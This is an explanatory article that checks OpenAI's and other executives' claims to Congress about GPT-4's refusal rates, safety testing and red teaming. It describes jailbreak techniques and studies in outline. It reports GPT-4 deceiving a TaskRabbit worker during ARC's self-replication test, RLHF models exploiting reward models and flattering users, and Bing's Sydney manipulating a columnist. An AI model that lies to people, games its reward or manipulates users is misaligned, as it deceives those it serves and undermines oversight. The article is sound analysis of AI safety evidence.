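# How accurate were AI executives' claims to Congress about controlling their models?

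## What executives told Congress and how their claims can be checked

Between 2023 and 2025, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and IBM testified to the US Congress about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Anthropic makes a model called Claude. Both companies build large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and write replies to what users type. Microsoft and IBM are older technology firms that sell AI alongside other software.

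Much of the executives' testimony was about how their companies control their models by training them to behave well, testing them before release and keeping people in charge of them. A controllability claim is a statement that a developer can make an AI system behave as intended, detect when it does not, or stop it. In May 2023, for example, OpenAI told senators that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests than any other widely used model of similar ability. It also said that it had tested GPT-4 for more than six months and that any new system undergoes independent audits before release.

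Legislators had reason to want accurate answers, because how much regulation AI companies need depends partly on how well they already control what they build. At the May 2023 hearing, whose official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), senators discussed whether AI developers should need a licence, whether a new agency should oversee them, and whether people harmed by AI should have a guaranteed right to sue. Few members of Congress could judge the companies' control for themselves, and Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many "Members of Congress do not understand artificial intelligence."

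### What a hearing produces

A witness usually submits a prepared statement before the hearing. It can run to many pages and include references, and the committee prints it with the record. At the hearing, the witness summarizes the statement aloud in a few minutes and then answers questions. Legislators may later send written questions, called questions for the record. The witness answers in writing, and the committee publishes the exchange.

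The Senate Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, so those who testified there spoke under oath. The oath requires honesty, but a witness who answers from memory can still get a fact wrong, and the format gives members little time to notice. At a hearing in May 2023, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave each senator seven minutes, and thirteen senators took a turn in just under three hours. Senator Chris Coons asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether it would work better to train models on written principles. Altman began by explaining why OpenAI releases models at all, and Coons had to steer him back to the question with two and a half minutes left. Senator Lindsey Graham gave Altman one minute to explain how AI could change warfare.

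Written questions allow more precision than live testimony. Blumenthal kept the record open for a week, and four senators sent questions to Altman. Kennedy asked for a list of the tests for dangerous capabilities that OpenAI runs on its models. Altman (2023) replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record* by enclosing the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI reports the model's tests, known risks and safeguards. He gave page numbers for the evaluations and safeguards, so anyone can look them up, which is rarely possible with spoken answers at a hearing.

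Some hearings produce no written follow-up questions. The record of the July 2023 hearing with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists none in its contents, so the only published questions are those asked at the hearing.

Five hearings supply the statements examined here.

| Date | Committee | Witness | Type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
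| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | Refusal of harmful requests; testing and audits before release |
| 16 May 2023 | Same subcommittee | Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer, IBM | Human control of AI systems |
| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic | Training by written principles; understanding how models work |
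| 12 September 2023 | Same subcommittee | Brad Smith, president, Microsoft | Human control of AI systems |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Sam Altman, chief executive, OpenAI | Time spent on safety testing |
| 25 June 2025 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Jack Clark, co-founder, Anthropic | Detecting dangerous behaviour through tests |

The 2023 hearings were about writing rules for AI, while the Commerce Committee's May 2025 hearing was about winning a race with China. Fortune (2025) described the legislators at the 2025 hearing as "largely friendly and deferential". They could easily have let a claim about safety testing pass without comment, whatever they thought of it.

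### How developers train and test their models

**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of internet text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but at this stage it may continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. In the second stage, RLHF, people rate samples of the model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the developer repeatedly adjusts the model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

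For GPT-4, OpenAI added an automatic grader. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that copies of GPT-4 compared each answer with a written rubric and classified it as, for example, a well-phrased refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content (output that OpenAI's usage policy forbids) or a safe answer. The training rewarded refusals of harmful requests. It also rewarded answers to harmless ones, because models can become too cautious. An early version of GPT-4 declined to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later version gave a health warning and then listed some options.

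RLHF can change how often a model gives the kind of answer the raters wanted, but it cannot install a rule that the model must obey. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, told the senators that developers gather labelled examples of harm and check whether a new case resembles them, an approach he considered too narrow. OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness, writing that after RLHF its models "can still be brittle on unsafe inputs". Jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse, still worked on GPT-4 at its release. OpenAI also found that RLHF made no significant difference to the model's exam results. That suggests RLHF changes how the model answers but leaves the knowledge from the first stage of training largely in place, so a successful jailbreak can bring it out.

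Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, has a similar aim. A model critiques and ranks answers using a written list of principles, doing some of the work that human raters would otherwise do.

In **red teaming**, people or programs try to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for this in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. The company first guessed where the worst risks lay, the experts probed those areas, and the developers made changes before the next round of testing. One tester connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools and asked for a compound similar to a leukaemia drug. The model found alternatives that were for sale. The drug was a harmless choice, but the company noted that the same steps could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

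A red team can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but finding nothing shows only that those testers found no fault in the time they had. OpenAI acknowledged this limit. It wrote that the exercise was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks", and that its experts tended to be highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, which affected what they thought to try.

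Developers supplement red teaming with automatic tests that produce numbers. OpenAI gave GPT-4 prompts designed to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and other forbidden material, then used software and human reviewers to classify the replies. Tests like these can yield a refusal rate, the share of a given set of forbidden requests that a model declines. The rate depends on the requests chosen, because blunt ones are easier to recognise than disguised ones. A model that declines most blunt requests may still answer many disguised ones.

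**Dangerous-capability evaluations** test whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as copying itself or helping to make a weapon. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether that program, running on a cloud server with a little money, could earn more and set up further copies.

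They broke the problem into smaller tasks, including a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding the model's traces on a server. One task required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution. But ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the overall task, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own.

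The word "probably" matters because ARC could not fine-tune the model (give it extra training for the task) and did not have the version that OpenAI released. The released version had improvements in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. A single success in an evaluation can establish that a danger exists, but a failure is weaker evidence of safety because it applies to one version of a model with the tools and effort the testers gave it. Treating a failure as evidence of safety also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

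**Interpretability** research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, while the other methods examine only its inputs and outputs. Amodei told the Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023 that it meant "trying to understand why AI systems behave the way they do". This is hard because a language model consists of billions of numbers set during training, rather than instructions written by a programmer, so nobody can read the rules it follows directly. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that accompany a certain topic or behaviour, hypothesise what a pattern represents, and then alter it to see whether the output changes as they expected.

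When the output changes in that way, they have good evidence about the cause of one behaviour. In principle, the approach could reveal a harmful tendency that no test had triggered. But to rule out such tendencies, a developer would need to understand far more of the model than the few patterns it had traced.

### Comparing a claim with the evidence

To check a claim, a reader can start with the source the witness cited, often the company's own paper, and see whether it reports the same result for the same model under the same conditions. A witness can quote a number correctly but misstate what it measures, for instance by presenting the refusal rate on one list of prompts as the rate for requests in general.

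A claim can also be checked against research that was public on the day of the hearing. A witness may quote one paper correctly but leave out another, perhaps from the same company, with contrary findings. A study published after the hearing cannot count against a witness who had no access to it.

The last, separate step is to check each claim against later findings. These can show whether the claim held up, but not whether the witness should have known that at the time. A fair summary of the evidence in 2023 may look wrong by 2025, and a witness who had no evidence for a claim was not being careful, even if later tests confirm it.

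Each claim then receives one of five verdicts:

- Supported: the evidence bears out the claim as the witness worded it.
- True but incomplete: the words are accurate, but the witness left out something a legislator would have needed in order to judge what the claim was worth.
- Overstated: the evidence supports a weaker or narrower claim than the one the witness made.
- Contradicted: the evidence is incompatible with the claim.
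- Cannot be checked: the company has not published enough for an outsider to decide.

Each verdict is based on what was public on the day of the hearing, unless a later date is given. A verdict covers a single statement, so the same witness can receive different verdicts at one hearing. It is not a judgement of the witness's motives. Qualifications in a prepared statement count in the witness's favour even if the witness left them out when speaking, because members could read the written text.

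A claim is "unchallenged" if no member of Congress questioned it at the hearing or in the published written questions. Objections from other witnesses do not count. Marcus, for example, told the senators that nobody could "remotely guarantee" that current systems were safe, but as a witness he could not require the companies to respond.

The definition also leaves out private conversations and letters that members send later on their own. Blumenthal mentioned during the May hearing that he had spoken with Altman privately. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both of Massachusetts, quoted Altman's 2023 written testimony about testing before release in a later letter to him. A claim that counts as unchallenged may therefore have met with doubts elsewhere in Congress.

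### An error about GPT-4's training date

A small mistake from the May 2023 hearing shows how the check works. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Altman whether local newspapers should be paid for their content. Altman answered that GPT-4 was not a good way to find recent news because the current version "ended training in 2021".

Altman cited no source, but his claim can be checked against his company's own documentation, which had been public since March. OpenAI says in the system card that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. In the technical report, it says that the vast majority of the model's initial training data ends in September 2021, and adds in a footnote that a small amount is more recent. The dates differ because a developer can keep adjusting a model for many months using text that stops at an earlier point. Altman seems to have given the year of the data cut-off as the year in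 which training ended.

Documents available the day Altman testified contradict his claim. The mistake was harmless, because his main point, that the model knew little about recent events, was correct.

Nobody in the room corrected Altman. Klobuchar moved on to a question about transparency, and Marcus, who spoke next, discussed the need for data about how models work. An attentive listener could have noticed a problem later, when Altman told Senator Josh Hawley that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training ended before releasing GPT-4. That fits an end date of August 2022, about seven months before the release in March 2023. If training had ended in 2021, the wait would have been more than fourteen months.

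Kennedy, Thom Tillis and Dick Durbin did not raise the date in their written questions either. But the Senate did receive the correct date, in the first paragraph of the introduction to the system card that Altman submitted for the record with his June answers.

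## OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 refuses more than 99% of disallowed requests

In the statement he submitted for the May 2023 hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that when asked to produce disallowed content, "GPT-4 refuses to do so more than 99% of the time." In a later passage on children's safety, he added that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to such requests than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. He used neither figure aloud. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told the subcommittee in his opening remarks that GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests "than any other widely deployed model of similar capability".

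A senator who read the first figure could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had nearly solved the problem of harmful answers. To his credit, Altman cautioned in the next sentence that the models "can generate disallowed or inaccurate information in some cases", but this caution doesn't specify how many cases or what kind. Readers have to check his source to find out.

### What is on the pages Altman cited

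A footnote to the 99% sentence sends the reader to pages 22 to 24 of the GPT-4 system card. (The numbers printed on those pages are 62 to 64, because the card follows the technical report in a combined document.)

The 99% figure does not appear on pages 22 to 24. On page 22, OpenAI describes how it trained the model to refuse. Page 23 has sample instructions for the automatic grader and a bar chart of "incorrect behavior". Page 24 reports the 82% reduction, a 29% improvement in how often GPT-4 follows policy on sensitive subjects such as medical advice, and a test of toxic language. Altman or his staff must have either worked out the 99% from these pages, where two items could yield it, or taken it from results that OpenAI had not published.

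The bar chart is the more likely source of the 99% figure. OpenAI gave GPT-4 and two earlier models a "challenging set of prompts" and counted how often each responded incorrectly. If GPT-4's error rate on disallowed prompts was below 1%, it responded correctly more than 99% of the time. But OpenAI printed no values on the bars, and the vertical axis runs to 50%, so 1% is a fiftieth of its height. A reader can see that GPT-4 did much better than the earlier models, but cannot tell an error rate of 0.7% from one of 1.3%.

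OpenAI also does not say on these pages what counts as an error. The grader it used in training separated refusals in the desired style from evasive ones. GPT-4 refused more often than the chart implies if OpenAI counted evasive refusals as errors, and less often if it counted harmless replies that were not refusals as correct.

The other possible source of the figure is the toxicity test. OpenAI used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, and found that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Subtracting 0.73 from 100 gives 99.27, which fits "more than 99%". However, the test measures whether a model continues a sentence fragment with toxic text, not whether it refuses a request for forbidden content. A model that writes politely could score well and still give instructions for making a weapon.

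The 82% figure helps to distinguish between the two possible sources of the 99% figure. A fall from 6.48% to 0.73% is an 89% reduction, so the 82% must come from a different test. In the technical report, OpenAI refers to the bar chart in the same sentence as the 82%. If Altman's two figures describe one test, the 99% also comes from the chart.

OpenAI has edited the system card since the May 2023 hearing. A passage on page 22 now mentions DALL·E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released months after the hearing. OpenAI acknowledges there that GPT-4 sometimes refused a request in English but accepted it in Morse code. Senators could not have read this passage at the time, so it does not count against the statement. The edit probably does not explain why the 99% figure is missing from the system card, because the technical report gives the same results and also omits the figure.

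### What the test could have measured

Even if the chart does put GPT-4's error rate below 1%, that result would apply to a single list of prompts, and OpenAI published neither the list nor its length.

A short test cannot establish an error rate below 1%. A model with a true error rate of 1% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of making no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen prompts, and that chance drops below 5% only when *n* reaches about 300. By the same standard, if a model made no mistakes on 100 prompts, a tester could rule out only error rates above about 3%.

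OpenAI also chose which subjects to test, building its automatic tests around content it considered high-risk and content it was already training the model to avoid. GPT-4 probably did better on these tests than it would have on disallowed requests that nobody at the company had thought of.

The claim is also limited by language, because OpenAI designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English. It warned in a footnote that they "have not been robustly tested for multilingual performance". At the hearing, Senator Alex Padilla asked how OpenAI and IBM ensured "language and cultural inclusivity" in their models. Altman answered that GPT-4 was "pretty good at a large number of languages" and described a partnership with the government of Iceland. He addressed how well the model performs in those languages, but did not mention that its refusals might be less reliable in them.

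OpenAI's 99% claim refers to disallowed content "as defined by our usage policies", without exception, but those policies also prohibit uses that a refusal test can't measure. Altman listed violent content, malware, fraud and high-volume political campaigning among the prohibited uses. A single campaign message breaks no rule, so there is no reason for the model to refuse it. Altman made a similar point to Klobuchar, who had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota and received one that sent voters to a made-up address. He replied that OpenAI can detect someone producing such tweets in bulk, "even if generating one tweet is okay". OpenAI depends on monitoring to catch this kind of misuse, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how well the monitoring works.

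### What an 82% reduction implies

Altman copied the 82% figure accurately from the system card, but a percentage reduction doesn't show a model's starting or final error rate. An 82% reduction could be a fall from 50% to 9%, or from 5% to 0.9%.

An 82% reduction means that GPT-4's error rate is 0.18 times GPT-3.5's on the same test. If GPT-4's error rate is below 1%, as the 99% claim implies, then GPT-3.5's is below about 5.6% (1% / 0.18). GPT-3.5 must then have responded correctly to at least 94% of the disallowed prompts.

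GPT-3.5's score of 94% is surprisingly good. The model powered the original ChatGPT, and users had been jailbreaking it and sharing the prompts that worked since soon after its release in November 2022, so the test cannot have contained many of those prompts. OpenAI called the test set challenging, and perhaps it was as plainly worded requests go, but it seems to measure little of how the models respond to users who disguise what they want.

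This reasoning holds only if both figures come from the same test. If they do not, nobody outside OpenAI can work out either model's error rate. The baseline is also uncertain, because the chart shows two earlier models, both from the GPT-3.5 family, and OpenAI does not say which one it used for the comparison.

Altman's statement about the 82% figure is **true but incomplete**. He left out the error rates, which a legislator would need to judge the size of the remaining problem. He also cited the figure in a passage on protecting children, although OpenAI reports it for disallowed content as a whole.

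### Jailbreaks and repeated attempts

On the first page that Altman cited, OpenAI warns, much as it does in its technical report, that its models are "still quite brittle" after RLHF. It had paid people to try to get round GPT-4's refusals and then trained the model on their attempts, which helped but did "not fully solve the problem of 'jailbreaks'". On the opening page of the card, OpenAI calls its safety measures in general limited and writes that they "remain brittle in some cases".

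OpenAI published two jailbreaks that worked on the version of GPT-4 it was releasing. One asked the model to play a role in which its usual rules were reversed. The other used the system message, the text a software developer writes to set the model's behaviour before a user types anything. OpenAI called the second method "one of the most effective methods of 'breaking' the model currently".

Altman's prepared statement does not mention jailbreaks. Someone who read only the statement would learn that GPT-4 sometimes produces disallowed content, but might well assume that this happens at random, about once in every hundred requests. According to the system card, people can cause these failures deliberately.

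Even if GPT-4's failures are random, they become likely over repeated attempts. If it refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that it refuses all of 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Someone who tries 100 times therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 69 attempts are enough for a 50% chance.

The calculation could be wrong in either direction, because real attackers do not make independent random attempts. A model could average 99% by always refusing 99 of the 100 prompts on a list and always answering the other one, in which case an attacker would succeed on the first try with that prompt and never with the rest. Attackers also reword requests after a refusal and copy what has worked for other people, so once somebody posts a working jailbreak, the average over OpenAI's list no longer describes the next user's chances. On the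 other hand, OpenAI warns, suspends or bans users who repeatedly send forbidden prompts, so an attacker may not get 100 attempts.

Altman's 99% claim is **overstated**. At best, the evidence supports a claim about one unpublished list of prompts, mostly or entirely in English, on subjects OpenAI selected. Altman applied the figure to requests for disallowed content in general. The verdict is not "contradicted" because he told senators in his next sentence that refusals sometimes fail. No senator asked him about the 99% or the 82% during the hearing.

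### The comparison with other companies' models

Altman's spoken claim needs different evidence, because it compares GPT-4 with "any other widely deployed model". OpenAI's refusal chart includes only OpenAI's own models. The system card does compare GPT-4 with a model from Anthropic, but on a test of whether answers are true.

The words "of similar capability" make the claim even harder to test. In the technical report, OpenAI lists a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 on a standard exam covering 57 subjects, and 70.7% for the best model from another developer under similar conditions. GPT-4 therefore had few equals in the spring of 2023, and perhaps none, by OpenAI's own account. If there was no model of similar capability, Altman's claim was true no matter how GPT-4 behaved. If he meant somewhat weaker rivals, testing the claim would require their refusal rates, which OpenAI had not published. The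 claim **cannot be checked**, though it may well have been correct, given how much GPT-4 had improved on its predecessors.

One senator, Mazie Hirono, told Altman that the remark had intrigued her and asked what he considered a harmful request. He named violent content, encouragement of self-harm and adult content. OpenAI refuses all adult content because it cannot reliably separate the harmful kind from the rest. Hirono then asked whether a widely shared fake picture of Donald Trump being arrested counted as harmful. Altman answered that generated images should carry a label, but did not say whether OpenAI's systems would refuse to make such a picture. Her question exposed a difficulty with the claim, because a company that decides what counts as harmful also decides which requests its refusal rate covers.

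### Whether RLHF gives a model values

Coons asked whether constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles, would be more effective than training a model to avoid content that people had identified as harmful. Altman eventually replied that giving models values "up front" was extremely important and that RLHF was "another way of doing that same thing".

He was right in a loose sense. OpenAI told its human raters which kinds of request the model should refuse, and the automatic grader's rubrics resemble a list of rules, so somebody's values went into both. But those values reach the model only through the ratings and the program that predicts them. The resulting model can depart from the original instructions, and by May 2023 researchers had described several ways in which it does.

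OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave undesired responses to some prompts because the raters had not been told clearly enough what to reward. Raters' own preferences can also cause problems. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement, whatever the written instructions require. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that models tend to repeat back the answer a user seems to want, which is called sycophancy, and that this can get worse as models grow. It cited a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which also found that RLHF did not remove this tendency.

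The program that predicts the ratings can also mislead. In October 2022 three OpenAI researchers, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" model in place of people, trained smaller models to predict its ratings, and then trained a language model to score well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's score peaked and then fell, because the language model had begun to exploit the smaller models' mistakes. The gold score roughly followed *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* measures how far training had moved the language model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the size of the smaller model and the amount of data used to train it. The first term is the benefit of training and the second is the loss from relying on an imperfect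 predictor. A developer can avoid most of that loss by stopping early enough, but has to know where the peak is.

In April 2023, a month before the hearing, Yotam Wolf and colleagues made a more general argument in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treated a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if an unwanted behaviour still has any probability above zero after training, some prompt will make the model likely to show it. Longer prompts can raise the probability further. The proof does not show how hard such a prompt is to find, and a real model may not satisfy the assumptions. The result is consistent with OpenAI's observation that training made jailbreaks rarer but did not eliminate them.

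Altman's comparison of RLHF with giving a model values is **true but incomplete**. Both methods steer a model towards values people have chosen, but he did not add that the model may fail to adopt them. Coons had also asked which approach was more effective, and Altman did not say.

Altman then argued that policymakers and the wider world need tools to say, "Here's the values, and implement them." As a statement about what ought to exist, this is **supported**, because nobody in 2023 could write down a value and be sure that a model would follow it. Altman did not claim that the technical part was settled and only the choice of values remained, though a senator could have understood him that way.

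### Later tests of GPT-4 and its successors

*Jailbroken* (2023), published by Alexander Wei and colleagues two months after the hearing, systematically tested many jailbreaks on GPT-4 with a curated set of harmful requests. The strongest attack, which combined several techniques, drew harmful answers to 94% of the requests and clear refusals to only 3%. Nine of the attacks worked on at least half of the requests. The researchers also tried each attack with a harmless question, to check that it had not just scrambled the model's replies. GPT-4 still answered that question correctly under the strongest attack. Altman could not have known these results in May, but they confirm that the 99% figure did not hold for people who deliberately tried to get around the refusals.

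The toxicity result depended on the prompts in the same way. *DecodingTrust* (June 2023) tested GPT-4 on sentence fragments from the same collection that OpenAI had used. The probability of toxic output was 0.3% when the fragments were harmless and 31% when they were already toxic. With instructions designed to override the model's training, it rose to almost 100%. *DecodingTrust* used its own scoring method, so these numbers are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.73%.

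GPT-4 did better on *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts designed to identify models that reach a high refusal rate by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. It fully refused 6.4% of the prompts and partly refused another 2%. Almost all of the full refusals were to questions about the private details of fictional characters, 52% of which it refused. So GPT-4's refusals were fairly selective, and OpenAI had not achieved its low error rate by making the model refuse indiscriminately.

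Also in July 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, surveyed the training method's known weaknesses. They judged that better technique could fix some of them, but that others were inherent in the method and needed additional safeguards. OpenAI had recommended the same kind of layered safeguards in the GPT-4 system card.

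OpenAI's 2023 statement did not distinguish between standard and challenging forbidden requests, but the company has since begun to publish separate results for them. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, gives results for a set of each kind, and for harmless requests that a model should answer.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard forbidden requests: no unsafe output | 98% | 99% | 99% |
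| Challenging forbidden requests: no unsafe output | 83% | 92% | 85% |
| Harmless requests in the standard test: model complied | 71% | 79% | 71% |
| Harmless requests from XSTest: model complied | 89% | 92% | 85% |

GPT-4.5 scored 99% on the standard set, the same figure Altman had given for GPT-4 two years earlier. On the challenging set, its failure rate was about 15 times as high. It also refused 29% of the harmless requests in the standard test, so a high score on forbidden requests did not mean that the model could tell them from harmless ones. Seeing only the first row of these results would give a legislator a much better impression of the model than seeing all four.

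Even a challenging test is an uncertain guide to a model's behaviour after release, because ordinary users rarely write prompts like the ones in it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared two forecasts of how often a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in real use. One came from simulating its deployment with data from an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and the other from its results on challenging prompts. The researchers fixed the simulated forecast before looking at the rates measured in real use. The simulation predicted those rates better in six of nine categories of misbehaviour. The advantage was modest, and a statistical test put the probability of one at least as large arising by chance at just under 5%.

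## OpenAI's claim of six months of testing and independent audits for GPT-4

Altman's other main evidence that OpenAI had been careful with GPT-4 was the time the company had spent on it. He cited six months once in writing and three times aloud, in different words each time. The first version below comes from his prepared statement, and the others come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record.

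| Where | Altman's words |
|---|---|
| Prepared statement | "spent more than 6 months evaluating, testing, and improving the system" |
| Opening remarks | "over 6 months conducting extensive evaluations, external red teaming, and dangerous capability testing" |
| Answer to Coons | "well over 6 months with GPT-4, after we finished training it" |
| Answer to Hawley | "we waited more than 6 months to deploy it" |

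In his written testimony, Altman said OpenAI was improving the system while testing it. In his opening remarks, he mentioned improvement as part of the company's general practice, but then described those same months only as testing. Speaking with Senator Hawley, he mentioned only the wait before release. A senator who heard Altman but didn't read his testimony could have thought that OpenAI tested a finished model for half a year and then released it.

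Altman's footnote to the written version cites a company blog post and page 19 of the GPT-4 system card, where OpenAI says it spent "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. "Iteration" means repeatedly changing the model and testing it again, so this matches the written wording. When it launched GPT-4, OpenAI similarly said it had spent "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4", with results that were its best so far but "far from perfect", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog.

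### How OpenAI spent the months

The main dates are public, most of them in the system card:

- August 2022: GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts recruiting outside experts to test it.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on an older model.
- About 7 February 2023: Microsoft opens a preview of a new Bing search engine, with a chatbot that runs on an early version of GPT-4.
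- 10 March 2023: OpenAI conducts internal adversarial testing of the version of GPT-4 that it is about to launch.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.

OpenAI doesn't say which day in August training ended. The release came 225 days after August 1 and 195 days after August 31, so the wait was between about six and a half and seven and a half months, and "more than six months" is correct for any day in August.

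However, OpenAI had finished only the initial training in August. The company then used its testers' findings to "retrain the model to be safer", as OpenAI puts it in the card, so the model released in March was a different version from the August one.

According to the card, OpenAI used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong in some of this retraining, to reduce factual errors. ChatGPT only became available to users on 30 November, so OpenAI cannot have finished the released version of GPT-4 before December. That version could have been tested for at most 15 weeks before its release.

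In the card, OpenAI dates only one test of the launch version, on 10 March, four days before release. The company says it had also tested "multiple similar versions" in the lead-up, but doesn't say how many, how similar they were or how long it spent on each.

Testing a series of changing versions gives weaker evidence about the last one than spending the same time testing that version alone. Retraining can remove one fault and introduce another, as it did when GPT-4 became too cautious, so the March version might fail a test that an October version had passed.

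OpenAI still had a good reason to work this way. If it had left the model unchanged during six months of testing, it would have found many faults and fixed none of them. Much of what it learned from testing one version also applied to the next. The outside experts' findings helped OpenAI decide which automatic tests to build, and it could rerun those on each new version. It also added prompts written by the experts to the training data. Four days may be enough to run many automatic tests on a final version, but not for many people to explore it for faults that nobody has thought of yet.

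### What the outside experts did

More than 50 outside experts took part in the red teaming, and OpenAI thanks 41 people by name in the card. OpenAI says the experts had access to early versions of GPT-4 and to later versions with some safety measures, which it calls "precursors" to the launch version. It does not list the launch version among those they tested.

The experts who studied weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers contained more mistakes. Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. One expert had it draft phishing emails aimed at a company's employees, which it did well when given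 background on them.

The number of testers, fifty, is a poor measure of how much testing took place. OpenAI does not report how many hours the experts worked, when each of them started and stopped, or how many versions each one saw. Someone who spent an afternoon with the model would count the same as someone who spent three months with it. The weapons experts also did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse GPT-4 in this way. OpenAI acknowledged that its recruitment probably favoured risks already prominent among academics and AI companies.

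OpenAI did not fix every problem that testers found. The system card compares answers from an early version and the launch version, and in most pairs the launch version refuses. But when a tester asked for an antisemitic remark phrased to get past Twitter's moderators, the early version suggested euphemisms and the launch version wrote a hostile sentence about followers of Judaism. The launch version also agreed to write a program that scored people's attractiveness by race and gender, after warning that the subject was controversial. To its credit, OpenAI published these failures, which show that a product can launch with known faults even after months of testing.

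### The Bing preview and "Sydney"

Altman's six months of testing run to 14 March, when OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. By then, members of the public had been using an early version for weeks through Microsoft's Bing preview. Microsoft corporate vice president Yusuf Mehdi wrote on launch day that anyone who had used the preview in the previous five weeks had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". GeekWire reported that people had widely assumed this, but Microsoft had not confirmed it before.

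Counting to 7 February, five weeks before 14 March, shortens the wait by 35 days, to between 160 and 190 days, depending on when in August the training ended. That is just over six months if training ended in the first week of August and a little over five if it ended in the last. OpenAI says that it had been preparing for the launch "since early August", so the claim of six months may be narrowly correct, but "well over 6 months", the phrase Altman used with Coons, is not.

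OpenAI could answer that the preview was limited, that Microsoft ran it and that it used an early version. In his prepared statement, Altman describes releasing models to "gradually larger groups of people" and learning from what happens, and a preview fits that description. But that would mean deployment began in February, unless the preview was a last stage of testing. In that case, Altman did not tell the senators that ordinary users were among the testers.

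The preview went badly enough to make the news. Users learned that the chatbot was code-named Sydney. It argued with people, and some long conversations with it turned strange. Fortune (2023) described chatbots of this kind insisting that false information was correct and trying to seduce users into leaving their spouses. In the best-known case, the chatbot urged Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to get a divorce.

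Marcus brought this up at the hearing when Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate power. He said Sydney had persuaded him to stop writing about technical matters and work on policy. The makers of two earlier systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, had withdrawn them after problems, and Marcus said he would have taken Sydney off the market for a while too if he had run Microsoft. He concluded that OpenAI might have good values, but other companies could buy into it and use its technology as they liked.

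According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Marcus did not say that Sydney had been running on GPT-4, although Microsoft had confirmed it two months earlier. Booker then asked Altman whether he worried about a few rich companies dominating AI. No senator asked how a version of GPT-4 that behaved like this had reached the public during the months of testing that Altman had described.

It would have been a fair question, though Sydney is weak evidence about the model OpenAI released in March. Microsoft had added its own instructions to an early version and connected it to a search engine, and either change could have contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also had five more weeks to work on the model. Sydney is better evidence about the testing, because ordinary users needed only days to find serious faults in long conversations, roughly half a year after the outside experts started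 work. Either the testers had missed these faults, or they had found them and the preview went ahead anyway. It is unclear from the system card which happened. OpenAI thanks the Bing team there for its "partnership on safe deployment" but does not discuss how the chatbot behaved.

### The exchange about a pause

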